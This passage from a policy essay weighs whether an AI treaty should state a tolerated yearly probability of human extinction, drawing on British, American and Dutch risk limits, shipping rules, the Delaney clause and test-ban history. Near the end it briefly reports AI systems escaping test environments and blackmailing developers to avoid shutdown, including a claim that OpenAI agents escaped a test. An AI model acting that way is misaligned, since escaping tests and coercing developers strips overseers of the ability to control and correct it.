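The public would hear about the ministers' clause after already hearing a 10% estimate of extinction risk. That could help the ministers, because the clause's limit of one in a million a year is about ten thousand times lower than Hubinger's estimate spread over the decade. A minister could say that the companies' own experts fear a one-in-ten chance of extinction and that the treaty forbids any risk close to that. Anthropic stated a risk and carried on, whereas a government enforcing the clause would stop companies that exceeded the limit. Quinnipiac found that 86% of Americans support making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if development slows.

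This defence would work only if people believed that permitted systems met the limit. Suppose regulators licensed a new system and its developer's own head of safety still put the chance of extinction at 10%. The limit would then look fictitious, and ministers who defended it would sound like the Pentagon official. Having stated a number would embarrass them further, because everyone could see how far it was from the expert's.

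The reaction in September is also a poor measure of political punishment. People were angry at companies, and 74% of Americans already had little or no trust in the people who run them. Senators could take the public's side. Ministers who signed the clause would be the target of the anger, and their rivals would be eager to keep the story going, so the September reaction may understate the punishment they would face. It may also overstate that punishment, because Hubinger's number was much larger and came with an admission that nobody had a plan.

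The large audience did not lead to visible penalties either. Anthropic was still preparing to sell its shares two months later. Democrats, who have stressed the need to regulate AI, won back control of Congress in November, but voters had many other reasons to choose them, and few had named AI as a priority in June.

Sanders and Van Hollen responded to a stated 10% chance of extinction without naming a chance they would accept. Sanders wanted a ban. Van Hollen wanted safeguards and testing, which would leave regulators to decide later what counts as a pass. The senators may have thought voters would punish them for naming an acceptable figure, or the idea may not have occurred to them, since it is easier to demand safety than to say how much risk is acceptable.

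## Tolerated probabilities that governments have published

The senators named no acceptable risk of extinction, but governments have often published the chance of death they will tolerate from reactors, chemical plants, floods and ships. These limits all cover harms much smaller than extinction, and most are in documents that few voters read.

### Britain's limits for nuclear power

Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended in 1986 that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish guidelines on tolerable risk. He thought judgements about what risk is tolerable should be based on public opinion, but that people had too little information to form an opinion. Many experts disagreed. Some said openly that ordinary people wanted to believe there was no risk, and that discussing it would only provoke objections. This was an early version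 of the argument that it is prudent not to state the number. HSE replied that many people were already worried, and published its guide in February 1988.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) started from the dangers people already faced at work. The most that any large group of British workers ordinarily accepted was a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 1,000. HSE judged that a member of the public should face no more than a tenth of that risk from any one plant, or 1 in 10,000 a year, which happened to match the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. It thought it unreasonable to demand costly improvements once the risk fell below 1 in a million.

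Between these two numbers, operators must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). They must take any further precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The duty to reduce risk comes from the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, but the numbers are only guidance.

The requirement to keep risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) partly addresses the objection that a ceiling lets companies stop reducing a risk once they are below it. An AI treaty could likewise require developers to keep reducing the risk after they had met the limit. However, the ministers' clause sets the limit at one in a million, the level at which the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) usually stops asking for further reductions.

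The government asked for comments on the guide by 6 May 1988, according to Hansard (1988), the record of Parliament, and officials published all of them that November. Michael Barnes QC later examined the guide at the public inquiry into a new reactor at Hinkley Point. He largely accepted it but wanted a limit of 1 in 100,000 for the public. In its 1992 revision, HSE kept 1 in 10,000 as the maximum for industry in general and adopted Barnes's figure as the benchmark for new nuclear stations. The most thorough public examination of the number therefore led to a stricter figure for those stations without raising the question of whether there should be one, though few ordinary voters take part in planning inquiries.

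HSE had less success with a limit for the whole country. In 1988 it suggested that one considerable accident every 10,000 years across all the reactors in a future programme would be just tolerable. By 1992 it had decided that such a limit was difficult or impossible to apply, because nobody knew how risky future designs would be and the government would approve stations one at a time. It went back to limiting the risk from each plant. A treaty limit on the total risk from AI would raise the same difficulty.

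### Accidents that kill many people

In 2001, HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* applied the framework to hazards generally. HSE proposed that an accident killing 50 or more people at a single industrial site is intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years.

The criterion came from Canvey Island on the Thames, where homes stood near a cluster of oil, gas and chemical installations. Parliament discussed reports on the danger, and ministers decided the risk was just tolerable once the companies had made improvements. This is the closest British precedent for the ministers' clause, because ministers accepted an estimated chance of mass death on behalf of the residents. However, the danger already existed, and closing the site would have had obvious costs.

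The criterion is also less strict than it sounds. HSE calls it a guideline to interpret with common sense, and later estimated that about 50 of Britain's roughly 1,400 major hazard sites exceeded it. If all 1,400 sites were at the limit, Britain could expect an accident of this size every three or four years. The 1974 Flixborough explosion, the country's worst post-war chemical plant disaster, killed 28 people.

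Staying within a published limit does not protect a government from public anger. In 1993 four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay. The risk of death from such activities had been low, but the government proposed the kind of licensing system it normally reserved for explosives or nuclear plants, and the proposal won support in a public consultation. HSE concluded that society expects a very high standard of care from organisations that look after young people, whatever the average risk.

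### The argument over Britain's number in 2026

After nearly forty years, British ministers want more control over what the framework means. In 2025, a taskforce led by the economist John Fingleton recommended that the government, rather than individual regulators, define the national standard for tolerable risk, as Nuclear Engineering International reported.

The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) kept the 1988 framework but said the nuclear industry had come to apply it too cautiously. Its example is the regulator's target of 0.02 millisieverts of radiation a year for members of the public, when the average person in Britain receives 2.6 from all sources. At the usual estimate of a 5% chance of fatal cancer per sievert, 0.02 millisieverts carries a risk of one in a million, the HSE figure from which the regulator derived its target. Ministers thought that reducing exposure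 to that level cost a lot and did nothing for health.

The government promised that an expert panel would define the terms by June and that a law would define "grossly disproportionate" by the end of the year. Wangmo (2026) reported on 30 September, in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, that some of the risk definitions were more than 90 days late. The nuclear regulator had meanwhile consulted the public on its revised safety principles and expected to publish them in December, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026).

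In Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026), the academics Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone accused the government of downplaying safety risks and denying that there were any trade-offs. They wanted ministers to be more open about those trade-offs, and did not object to the government putting a number on death. Their complaint is consistent with the American response to the value of a statistical life, where people objected to changes that seemed to protect them less.

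### American and Dutch limits

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set its safety goals as a share of the risks people already run. A nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to either a neighbour's risk of being killed in an accident or the local population's risk of dying of cancer. The NRC issued the goals in 1983 and, after evaluating them, adopted a final version in 1986. Many industry commenters had asked for a limit of 1%.

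At the time, an American's chance of dying in an accident was roughly 1 in 2,000 a year, and 0.1% of that is 1 in 2 million. The ministers' clause would therefore allow about twice as much added risk to each American as the accident goal allows to a person living beside a reactor. The goals are a policy statement rather than a regulation, but the NRC has used them to develop guidelines for deciding when existing plants need new safety features.

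The Netherlands has gone further and put its limits into law. In 2000 a fireworks depot exploded in Enschede and killed 23 people. Public alarm led the government to make its risk limit binding in 2004, so that new homes could not be built where a nearby industrial site gave a resident more than a one-in-a-million chance of death each year.

For accidents that kill many people, Dutch officials used a guide value that local authorities could exceed if they explained why. The permitted frequency fell a hundredfold for each tenfold increase in deaths: once in 100,000 years for an accident killing 10 people, once in 10 million years for one killing 100, and once in a billion years for one killing 1,000.

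Dutch flood standards also began with a disaster, the 1953 flood that killed more than 1,800 people. A government committee later recommended that the sea defences of central Holland should withstand any water level likely to occur more than once in 10,000 years. Since 2017, an annex to Dutch law has listed a permitted probability of flooding for each stretch of dike. The state is reducing a natural danger rather than permitting a new one, and it aims to ensure that by 2050 nobody living behind a dike has more than a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of drowning in a flood.

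### Numbers in international agreements

Aviation regulators usually put numeric probabilities in guidance rather than in binding rules. American and European rules require that a failure which would destroy an airliner be "extremely improbable", which official guidance interprets as about one in a billion per flight hour. Regulators derived this figure from accident records, which do not exist for human extinction. Serious accidents had happened about once per million flight hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has around 100 possible faults that would destroy it, so they divided that rate by 100.

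The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, also publishes a "target level of safety" for keeping aircraft apart. For aircraft separated by height, the target is five fatal accidents per billion flight hours. Governments agreed to binding standards on separation, but the number is in the supporting technical manuals. Most of the Australians in Noetel's survey who wanted AI to be as safe as flying have probably never heard of this target.

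The strongest precedent for a number in a treaty comes from shipping. The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea requires designers to calculate how likely a ship is to survive a collision that breaches its hull. They work out

*A* = Σ *pᵢsᵢ*

where *pᵢ* is the probability that the damage floods a particular group of compartments, and *sᵢ* is the probability that the ship survives that flooding. The total, *A*, must be at least as high as a required index, *R*. For a new passenger ship carrying 5,000 people, *R* is about 0.89. Governments have therefore agreed by treaty to allow ships with about an 11% chance of being lost after such a collision.

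Naval architects use the index more to compare designs than to predict sinkings. The convention doesn't state the 11%, which comes from subtracting 0.89 from one. The formula is in the regulations annexed to the convention, which are as binding on governments as its articles. Governments can tighten the formula without ratifying a new treaty, because an amendment takes effect unless enough of them object by a set date. Few passengers noticed when governments raised the required index for new passenger ships from 2020.

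The rules for bringing rocks back from Mars deal with a danger to the whole planet. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires governments to avoid "adverse changes" to the Earth's environment from extraterrestrial matter, but gives no probability. In 2012 a European Science Foundation panel recommended that a mission should have less than a one-in-a-million chance of releasing a single unsterilised particle at least 10 nanometres across. European space standards now include this limit. A release would probably harm nobody, so the tolerated chance of a catastrophe is much lower.

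Even so, many of the comments NASA received in 2022 on its plans for Martian samples were hostile, and one commenter wrote that no nation should put the whole planet at risk. That objection resembles the moral case against the ministers' clause. But the commenters chose to write in, so they may not represent the public, and they objected more to the mission than to its safety limit.

| Limit | Harm | Number | Where it appears |
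|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, industrial plants | Death of a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 a year | Guidance |
| Britain, large accidents | 50 or more deaths at one site | 1 in 5,000 a year | Guidance |
| United States, reactors | Death of people living nearby | 0.1% of their risk from other causes | Policy statement |
| Netherlands, industrial sites | Death of a resident | 1 in a million a year | Binding decree |
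| Netherlands, floods | Flooding past a stretch of dike | Varies by stretch | Annex to a law |
| Aircraft separation by height | Fatal accident | 5 in a billion flight hours | Technical manual |
| Passenger ship with 5,000 people | Loss of the ship after a collision | About 11% | Regulations annexed to a treaty |
| Samples from Mars | Release of one particle | 1 in a million per mission | Space standards |

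States can evidently name a tolerated chance of death, including by treaty, as in the shipping convention. But the further a number is from the main text of an agreement, the fewer people are likely to read it. The ministers' clause would state both the probability and the harm in a sentence anyone could understand.

### Compton's three in a million

Only one official is said to have set a numeric limit on the chance of destroying humanity. In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist working on the American atomic bomb, wondered whether its explosion might fuse the nitrogen in the air and set the whole atmosphere on fire. Robert Oppenheimer took the question to Arthur Compton, then his superior.

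Compton's answer became public in 1959, when the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with him in *The American Weekly*. She reported that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, three in a million comes to roughly 7,000 expected deaths. The ministers' clause would allow a similar number, 8,200, every year.

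There are good reasons to doubt Compton's figure. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found that the wartime report by Emil Konopinski, Teller and a colleague contained strong physical arguments against a runaway reaction, but no estimate of its probability and no results from which anyone could derive one. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work on the bomb, told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head". Bethe also said in a 1991 interview with Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, that Compton had never seen the calculations.

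Buck's interview is also suspect. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, many of its quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, so it is unclear how much of the conversation took place. Kent accepts the number because Compton never corrected a story that made him look willing to gamble with everyone's lives. But Compton died in 1962, and three years of silence doesn't prove much. He probably worried about the danger, but nobody has shown that he or anyone else applied a limit of three in a million before the test.

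Later writers disagree on the number. Horgan and The Guardian give it as one in three million rather than three in a million, which makes it nine times smaller. The Guardian did so in its report on Tegmark's proposal for a "Compton constant".

Compton's supposed limit was a secret until 1959, but Bethe (1946) wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that there had already been much public discussion of the fear behind it, that a bomb could ignite the atmosphere.

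Kent found no controversy after Buck's article. An argument broke out only in 1975, when the physicist H. C. Dudley retold the story in the *Bulletin*. Bethe replied that there had been "no chance whatever" of igniting the atmosphere. The director of the Livermore weapons laboratory also sent the government a response, *LLL Comments on "The Ultimate Catastrophe"* (Batzel, 1975).

The lack of public outcry in 1959 does not show that people will forgive a government for risking human extinction. Buck's readers already knew that the world had survived, and they may have thought that the alternative was a Nazi bomb, which would make the choice tragic rather than taboo. Compton himself reportedly said that he would rather accept Nazi slavery than risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind".

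### The collider that might have destroyed the Earth

Physicists came close to naming a tolerated probability again around 2000, when some people feared that a new particle collider at Brookhaven in New York might destroy the planet by creating a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would convert all the matter it touched.

Two groups of physicists gave theoretical reasons why this would not happen. They also used the Moon's long survival and the rate at which stars explode to calculate upper bounds on the risk. One group put the risk below 2 in 100 million over the collider's ten years and called this bound "safe and stringent". The other group calculated several bounds under different assumptions, and wrote in the first version of its paper that even a bound of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error".

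Kent objected that a bound is reassuring only if people would accept a risk of that size. With six billion people alive, a 2 in 100 million chance of extinction amounts to 120 expected deaths, and he thought no government would approve an experiment certain to kill 120 people. A bound of 1 in 10,000 would allow 600,000 expected deaths. The leader of a panel at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, called this multiplication "absurd".

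After Kent's criticism, the second group removed its reassuring descriptions and wrote that it was not trying to decide what risk was acceptable. By then, as Kent understood it, the American government had authorised the experiments based partly on the first version. Officials had used the physicists' adjectives in place of a safety limit. Kent wanted governments to agree on acceptable bounds well before such experiments, and to consult experts who had no stake in them.

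### Extending the limits to extinction

Kent also tried to work out what the limit should be, starting from British guidance on nuclear waste. The guidance called for reducing the risk until the yearly chance of seriously harming a small group of people was below one in a million. Kent took this harm to mean about five deaths. Scaling the limit from five deaths to six billion gave him about one in a million billion a year (10⁻¹⁵). When he also counted the people who might live over the next billion years, the limit fell to 10⁻²².

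Other official criteria give different answers. HSE's criterion for large accidents multiplies out to 50 × 1/5,000 = 0.01 expected deaths a year. If the permitted frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths, *N*, the limit is

0.01 / *N*

The Dutch guide value falls with the square of the number of deaths, so its limit is

0.001 / *N*²

The table compares them, rounding the world's population to 8 billion.

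| Deaths | British limit per year | Dutch limit per year | How much stricter the Dutch limit is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2.5 million | 500 times |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 10 million times |
| 8 billion | 1 in 800 billion | 1.6 in 10²³ | 80 billion times |

The ministers' figure of one in a million is 800,000 times looser than the British result of one in 800 billion. But the British result would be hard to take seriously as a treaty limit. Kent puts the chance of a 10-kilometre asteroid hitting the Earth, which could plausibly wipe out humanity, at one in 100 million a year. The British result would require the risk from AI to be 8,000 times lower than the risk from such an asteroid.

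Neither country designed its criterion for anything like extinction. HSE warned that its figure might not be valid even for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. Both criteria apply to a single site, and after an accident at one site a country can still help the survivors, punish the company and rewrite the rules. The starting point is also uncertain. In its earlier guide, HSE said the improved Canvey Island had a 1 in 5,000 yearly chance of an accident with more than 1,500 casualties. If all those casualties were deaths, the same method would give a limit on extinction of about 1 in 27 billion, which is 30 times looser.

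The gap between the two countries comes mostly from a moral judgement. Under the British line, one accident that kills 100 people is as bad as 100 accidents that kill one person each, while under the Dutch line it is 100 times worse. Both views are reasonable, and the choice between them makes a manageable difference to the tolerated probability of an accident at a chemical plant, but it changes the tolerated probability of extinction by a factor of billions. So negotiators can't present a limit on extinction as existing safety practice applied to a bigger accident. They would have to decide how much worse it is for everyone to die at once than for the same number of people to die in separate accidents.

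Whether the ministers' clause is lax or strict under the British framework depends on how the risk is measured. One in a million a year is broadly acceptable as a risk to each person, but it is 800,000 times too high when judged by the number of people who could die together. People who refuse any number could quote the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which believes that society finds some risks unacceptable when their consequences are "too extreme, however small the likelihood".

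## Whether prohibitions last because they state no number

Many people who refuse to name a tolerated probability of extinction want a red line instead. Some expect a red line to keep its political support longer than a numeric limit on the probability of the same danger, because nobody who signs it has to say how much risk remains. Such an agreement differs from Sunstein's incompletely theorized agreements in that it leaves out the remaining risk rather than the reasons for the rule.

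If prohibitions last because they state no number, politicians should struggle to replace a ban with a numeric limit, and where both kinds of rule cover the same danger, the numeric one should collapse sooner. Numeric limits that have lasted, like those for reactors and ships, count against this explanation. So do bans that collapsed although nobody had put a number on the risk they left. A ban that survives after scientists publish an estimate of the remaining risk is harder to interpret, because the estimate doesn't commit the legislators who passed the ban to tolerating that risk.

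### A ban on additives that cause cancer

The best-documented case is an American food law. In 1958 Congress barred officials from treating any food additive as safe if they found it could "induce cancer" in people or animals. This rule is called the Delaney clause, after the congressman who proposed it, and Congress passed nearly the same rule for colourings in 1960. With other poisons, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can consider how much of them people eat. But once it finds that an additive causes cancer in rats, it has to ban it, however small the dose.

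Congress had a scientific reason for leaving out a number. Arthur Flemming, the health secretary, told a House committee in 1960 that nobody knew how to establish a safe dose of a carcinogen, and he promised to ask for a different law if scientists found out. People who think nobody can estimate the risk of extinction from AI could ask for a red line on the same grounds.

The Delaney Clause covered only a small part of the cancer risk from diet. Merrill (1988), in *FDA's Implementation of the Delaney Clause*, cites an estimate that nearly a third of cancers are related to diet, but no more than 1% to chemical additives, even counting pesticides. Congress could therefore be strict about additives without declaring the remaining risk tolerable.

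### One in 19 billion

In 1986 the FDA approved two dyes for cosmetics, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, although both caused cancer in laboratory animals. Government scientists had estimated the lifetime risk to users at no more than one in 19 billion for the orange dye and one in nine million for the red. If all 8.2 billion people now alive used the orange dye, the expected number of resulting cancer cases would be less than 0.5. The FDA argued that it could ignore any lifetime risk below one in a million.

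Public Citizen, one of the groups now suing AI companies, took the agency to court and won. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), the D.C. Circuit refused, "with some reluctance", to allow an exception. The judges agreed that the risks were trivial. For comparison, they cited an estimate that eating one peanut containing the permitted amount of a mould toxin every 250 days carries a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of cancer. They also saw that the ban could make cosmetics more dangerous, because a manufacturer who could not use a dye with a one-in-20-million risk of cancer might switch to one with a one-in-10-million risk of some other harm. But they concluded that Congress had meant the rule to be rigid, and that only Congress could relax it.

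The judges suggested that Congress might have wanted such a rule to calm Americans, who were frightened of cancer, by showing resolve. Legislators also thought they were giving up very little, and an absolute ban is easy to defend when hardly anyone will miss what it forbids. Delaney himself said that colourings had no value "except so-called eye appeal".

The American Council on Science and Health (2012), an advocacy group that wanted to repeal the clause, complained that the clause's supporters called repeal a vote "for cancer". This is good evidence that replacing a ban with a number is politically dangerous, although the group had an interest in blaming its failure on its opponents' rhetoric.

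The group also made the ban look absurd by citing the one-in-19-billion figure, which is the risk the clause removes. Publishing such a number can therefore weaken support for a ban even if nobody asks about the risk that remains. The same tactic would currently backfire for AI, because an estimated risk of 10% makes a ban look more necessary.

### How officials lived with the ban

In practice, the clause was less absolute than its wording. Merrill, who had been the FDA's chief lawyer from 1975 to 1977, found that the agency had relied on it only four times to keep a substance out of food. Officials had found several ways around it. In 1973, for example, they proposed letting farmers add selenium to animal feed, although it had caused liver tumours in laboratory animals. Their reason was that the tumours appeared only at doses high enough to damage the liver first, and nobody formally objected.

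Better chemistry also kept widening the ban without any change in its wording. In 1955 chemists usually reported a pesticide residue below 0.05 parts per million as zero. FDA researchers surveying food in the early 1980s found 60 chemicals, 39 of which the 1955 methods would probably have missed. As tests improve, a red line on what AI systems can do might tighten in the same way.

In 1962 Congress allowed carcinogenic drugs for livestock as long as inspectors found "no residue" in the meat, but chemists could find a trace of almost anything if they looked hard enough. The FDA therefore had to decide which traces mattered. In 1973 it proposed counting meat as having "no residue" if the lifetime cancer risk from any traces was one in 100 million or less, and by 1977 it had relaxed this limit a hundredfold, to one in a million. A court threw out the 1977 regulation because the FDA had not let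 the public comment on some changes, but the agency kept the general approach.

Saccharin was a harder case because people wanted it. After a Canadian study found that the sweetener caused cancer in male rats, the FDA proposed in 1977 to ban it from food. Consumers, manufacturers and doctors who treated diabetic children protested, and Congress blocked the ban for two years, then renewed the block four times over the next decade. The public was angry with the officials who enforced the rule, not with politicians who accepted some risk of cancer. Unlike a risk of extinction, though, this was a risk people could avoid by not buying saccharin.

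### Replacing the ban for pesticides

The clause also covered pesticides that became concentrated in processed food. In 1988 the EPA found that four of them caused cancer, but it kept allowing them because it considered the risk negligible. In *Les v. Reilly* (1992), the Ninth Circuit ruled that the clause allowed no such exception. The ruling also threatened farmers because, according to the congressional auditors at the GAO, the EPA's policy was to forbid a pesticide on raw crops if it could not allow that pesticide in the processed food.

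In 1996 Congress took pesticides out of the clause by changing the definition of a food additive. The House passed the bill 417 to 0. Cross (1997) describes it in *The Consequences of Consensus* as a compromise between the food industry and environmental groups. This shows that politicians can abandon an absolute ban on carcinogens when both sides get something in return.

The law does not state the new number, however. It requires "a reasonable certainty that no harm will result", and the Congressional Research Service's *Pesticide Legislation* notes that it contains no quantitative standard of safety. The number appears in a report by a U.S. House committee, which expected the EPA to keep treating a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of cancer as negligible. The law also lets the EPA keep some older pesticides in use at up to twice the "safe" lifetime risk, without stating what that risk is.

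Environmentalists did not campaign against the one-in-a-million standard. In *The Nation's New Pesticide Law*, the Environmental Working Group criticised an earlier industry bill for leaving "negligible risk" undefined, and said the new standard had long meant one in a million. Turner, a lawyer who had written a well-known attack on the FDA for Ralph Nader, called the new standard more restrictive (Turner 2011). People who distrust a regulator may want a number because it stops the regulator from choosing a laxer one.

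The 1996 law also produced something close to a controlled comparison. If a chemical that causes cancer in rats reaches bread as a pesticide residue, the numeric limit applies, but if a baker adds it to the dough, the ban applies. Both rules have lasted thirty years. The pesticide rule's survival shows that a rule can last despite stating a number, but only in a case where the public is unlikely to see the number, because few voters read committee reports. The pesticide limit is also stricter than the ministers' clause. Spread over 70 years, a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of cancer is about one in 70 million a year, so the clause would expose each person to about 70 times as much annual risk, and that risk would be of death rather than cancer.

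### Red No. 3

The ban on colourings still forced the FDA to remove Red No. 3 from food and medicines in January 2025. In its order (Federal Register, 2025), the FDA agreed that the dye met the general safety standard. The dye caused thyroid tumours in male rats through a hormonal effect that has little relevance to people. The agency still had to withdraw it "regardless of the probability, or risk", as it had explained when it withdrew several food additives in 2018.

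However, the agency had already ended the use of Red No. 3 in cosmetics in 1990 because of the rat tumours, and it left the dye in food for another 35 years. It acted only after more than twenty groups, including Public Citizen, petitioned for a ban. Manufacturers have until January 2027 to remove the dye from food and until January 2028 to remove it from medicines.

This suggests another reason the clause has lasted. The petitioners only had to show that the dye caused cancer in an animal, and did not have to win an argument about how much cancer was acceptable. A red line in an AI treaty could give campaigners the same advantage, if they had a right to petition a regulator that had to answer them.

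### Nuclear tests and global temperatures

The governments that negotiated the nuclear test ban also considered a numeric limit before deciding not to set one. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed not to conduct underground weapons tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. From 1976 both said they would observe the limit, but they argued for years about whether the Soviets were exceeding it, because seismologists had to infer the size of each explosion from shaking far away. The United States did not ratify the 1974 treaty until 1990.

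In the 1990s, negotiators wanted a complete ban on nuclear tests, but the nuclear powers disagreed about what counted as a test. By later accounts, the United States wanted to allow explosions equal to about four pounds of TNT, Russia about ten tonnes, and France more than a hundred tonnes. Each figure suited the experiments that country wanted to continue. In August 1995 France and the United States both accepted a limit of zero, and the 1996 treaty forbids all nuclear explosions and does not specify a yield.

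The zero-yield limit ended a dispute over bargaining positions. There is little sign that negotiators dropped the four-pound limit because the public would have found it offensive, and a yield is not a probability of killing anyone. The ban did not end all arguments, and since 2019 the United States has accused Russia of breaking the zero-yield standard with tests so small that distant instruments could easily miss them. The treaty has never entered into force, and the US Senate rejected it in 1999. Even so, in the quarter-century after India and Pakistan tested in 1998, only North Korea is known to have exploded a nuclear weapon.

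In the Paris Agreement on climate change, governments agreed to hold warming "well below" 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C, but they did not say how likely success had to be. The likelihood they choose greatly affects how much the world can emit. In 2021 the UN's climate scientists estimated that the world could emit 500 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2020 onwards and have an even chance of staying within 1.5°C. For an 83% chance, it could emit only 300 billion, a difference of about five years of emissions at the current rate.

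A government satisfied with a 50% chance of staying within the temperature limit and a government that wanted 83% could therefore sign the same text, and neither had to tell its citizens what chance of failure it accepted. The agreement fits the claim about red lines in this respect, but there is no clear evidence that negotiators left out the odds because they feared voters. Stating a temperature also won support, since small island states campaigned for 1.5°C because they wanted a number they could hold larger countries to.

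### Other reasons why bans last

Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear strategy, gave a different explanation for why simple prohibitions hold. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), he argued that enemies who can't negotiate openly tend to settle on limits that stand out, such as a river or the difference between nuclear and ordinary weapons. His example was poison gas, which the armies in Europe did not use on the battlefield in the Second World War. Each side could understand "no gas" without discussing it, whereas "some gas" would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom.

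This explains the zero in the test ban better than a fear of stating the remaining risk does. It also implies that some numbers are easier to agree on than others. Regulators chose one in a million for pesticides, Dutch industrial sites and samples from Mars, although the harms have little in common. If negotiators could not derive a limit on extinction risk, they might settle on one in a million simply because it is familiar.

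A ban may also last because inspectors can tell when someone breaks it. The FDA can apply the Delaney clause with a rat study, but to apply a ceiling it has to estimate how much of a chemical people eat and what low doses do to them. Ease of checking can't explain every ban, though. It was no reason to prefer a ban on nuclear explosions to a four-pound limit, because a four-pound explosion is about as hard to detect under either rule.

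Governments also keep rules that suit them. By 1996 the United States had carried out more than a thousand nuclear tests, so a test ban preserved its lead in knowledge over countries that had done few or none. Such a rule can last whether or not it states a number, as long as each party would rather keep it than see everyone break it.

The political scientist Nina Tannenwald puts more weight on stigma. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), she asks why the United States did not use nuclear weapons in Vietnam or in the Gulf War of 1991, when its enemies had none. She concludes that protest movements and non-nuclear states had gradually made the bomb seem unlike any other weapon. American leaders felt this stigma as early as 1953, when the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, told colleagues that they would somehow have to destroy the taboo on atomic weapons, which they failed to do.

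The stigma may be weaker among the public than among leaders. In a 2017 study by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, about 60% of Americans approved of a hypothetical nuclear strike that killed 100,000 Iranian civilians to avoid losing 20,000 American soldiers. They were weighing some lives against others, which Tetlock's experiments suggest people find easier to accept.

Tannenwald's account is the hardest to separate from the claim about numbers. If governments agreed to tolerate a certain number of nuclear strikes each decade, they would be treating the bomb as an ordinary weapon, and its stigma would probably weaken. Leaving out the number may therefore help a taboo last even if it didn't create the taboo. A red line on AI would start with much less stigma, because people use AI every day.

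### The bans people forget

All these cases have a selection problem, because people remember the prohibitions that lasted. At The Hague in 1899, governments promised not to use shells designed to spread poison gas. In 1915 Germany released chlorine from cylinders at Ypres, and both sides soon fired gas shells as well. In the 1930s the main naval powers agreed that submarines must not sink merchant ships without first getting the crews to safety. The United States abandoned that rule within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

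Neither prohibition specified a tolerated level of harm. If most old prohibitions contained no number, most of those that lasted will contain none either, whatever the reason they lasted. To test whether omitting a number helps a prohibition last, historians would have to list every ban and every numeric limit that governments adopted over some period, including those that failed, and compare how long they lasted. They would also have to allow for how much each party wanted to break the rule.

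### Red lines for AI

Nearly all recent appeals for limits on AI propose red lines. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that prevent "universally unacceptable risks". On 7 September, Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, asked the countries involved in AI development to agree on what the technology must never do. He said that AI is too powerful if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails developers to avoid being turned off (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*).

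That month, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control, while President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it, according to Aguirre (2026) in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, called for licences and a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, especially AI that improves itself. In November Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen and said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front*.

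None of these appeals includes a probability. Their supporters may have left one out deliberately, or may think nobody could calculate it. The appeals also are not evidence of how long a red line would last, since governments haven't yet adopted one.

They face some of the problems that the FDA faced. Aguirre wants companies to "guarantee" that their systems are controllable and safe before getting a licence. No company can rule out every failure, so an official would have to decide how much doubt to allow, just as the FDA had to decide what "no residue" meant. Unless the treaty settled that question, the licensing manual could end up including a tolerated probability that ministers had never defended.

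Whether a red line lasts will also depend on how much people value what it forbids. Hardly anyone wants an AI system that blackmails its developers, so a ban on that resembles the ban on lipstick dyes. A ban on superintelligence is more like the ban on saccharin, because many people hope superintelligence will produce new medicines. Türk's line is also weak because OpenAI's agents had already crossed it in July by escaping from a test. On Schelling's account, a limit stops guiding behaviour once people see others cross it and carry on.

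Anthropic's promise to pause if it couldn't meet its own safety requirements is the clearest case of an AI commitment that contained no number and still failed. It lasted from September 2023 to February 2026. *Do not accept* cites a July 2026 assessment that found four AI companies had weakened or dropped promises to pause.

Anthropic never had to say how much risk would remain while it kept its conditional promise to pause, but it still dropped the promise, so leaving out the number was not enough to preserve it. The other explanations fit this case better. Outsiders could not easily tell when the condition for a pause had been met, because the company judged that itself. Anthropic also bore the burden of the promise alone, and it said it dropped the promise because rivals would not stop. A treaty that bound every major developer would weaken that excuse, whether or not it named a probability.

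## How wording changes the political cost of a number

A treaty could contain a number without repeating the ministers' clause. Its drafters could make the number a reason to stop a project, for example, or let engineers set it in an annex. Psychologists have tested how wording affects the way people read small risks, mostly with diseases, side effects and polluted water. Their results suggest that wording matters, but some changes of wording also alter what governments have to do.

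### One limit in several wordings

Suppose the drafters start from the natural risk of extinction. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, reasoned that this risk can't be very high, because modern humans have survived for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly rate *μ* is constant, the chance of surviving for *t* years is

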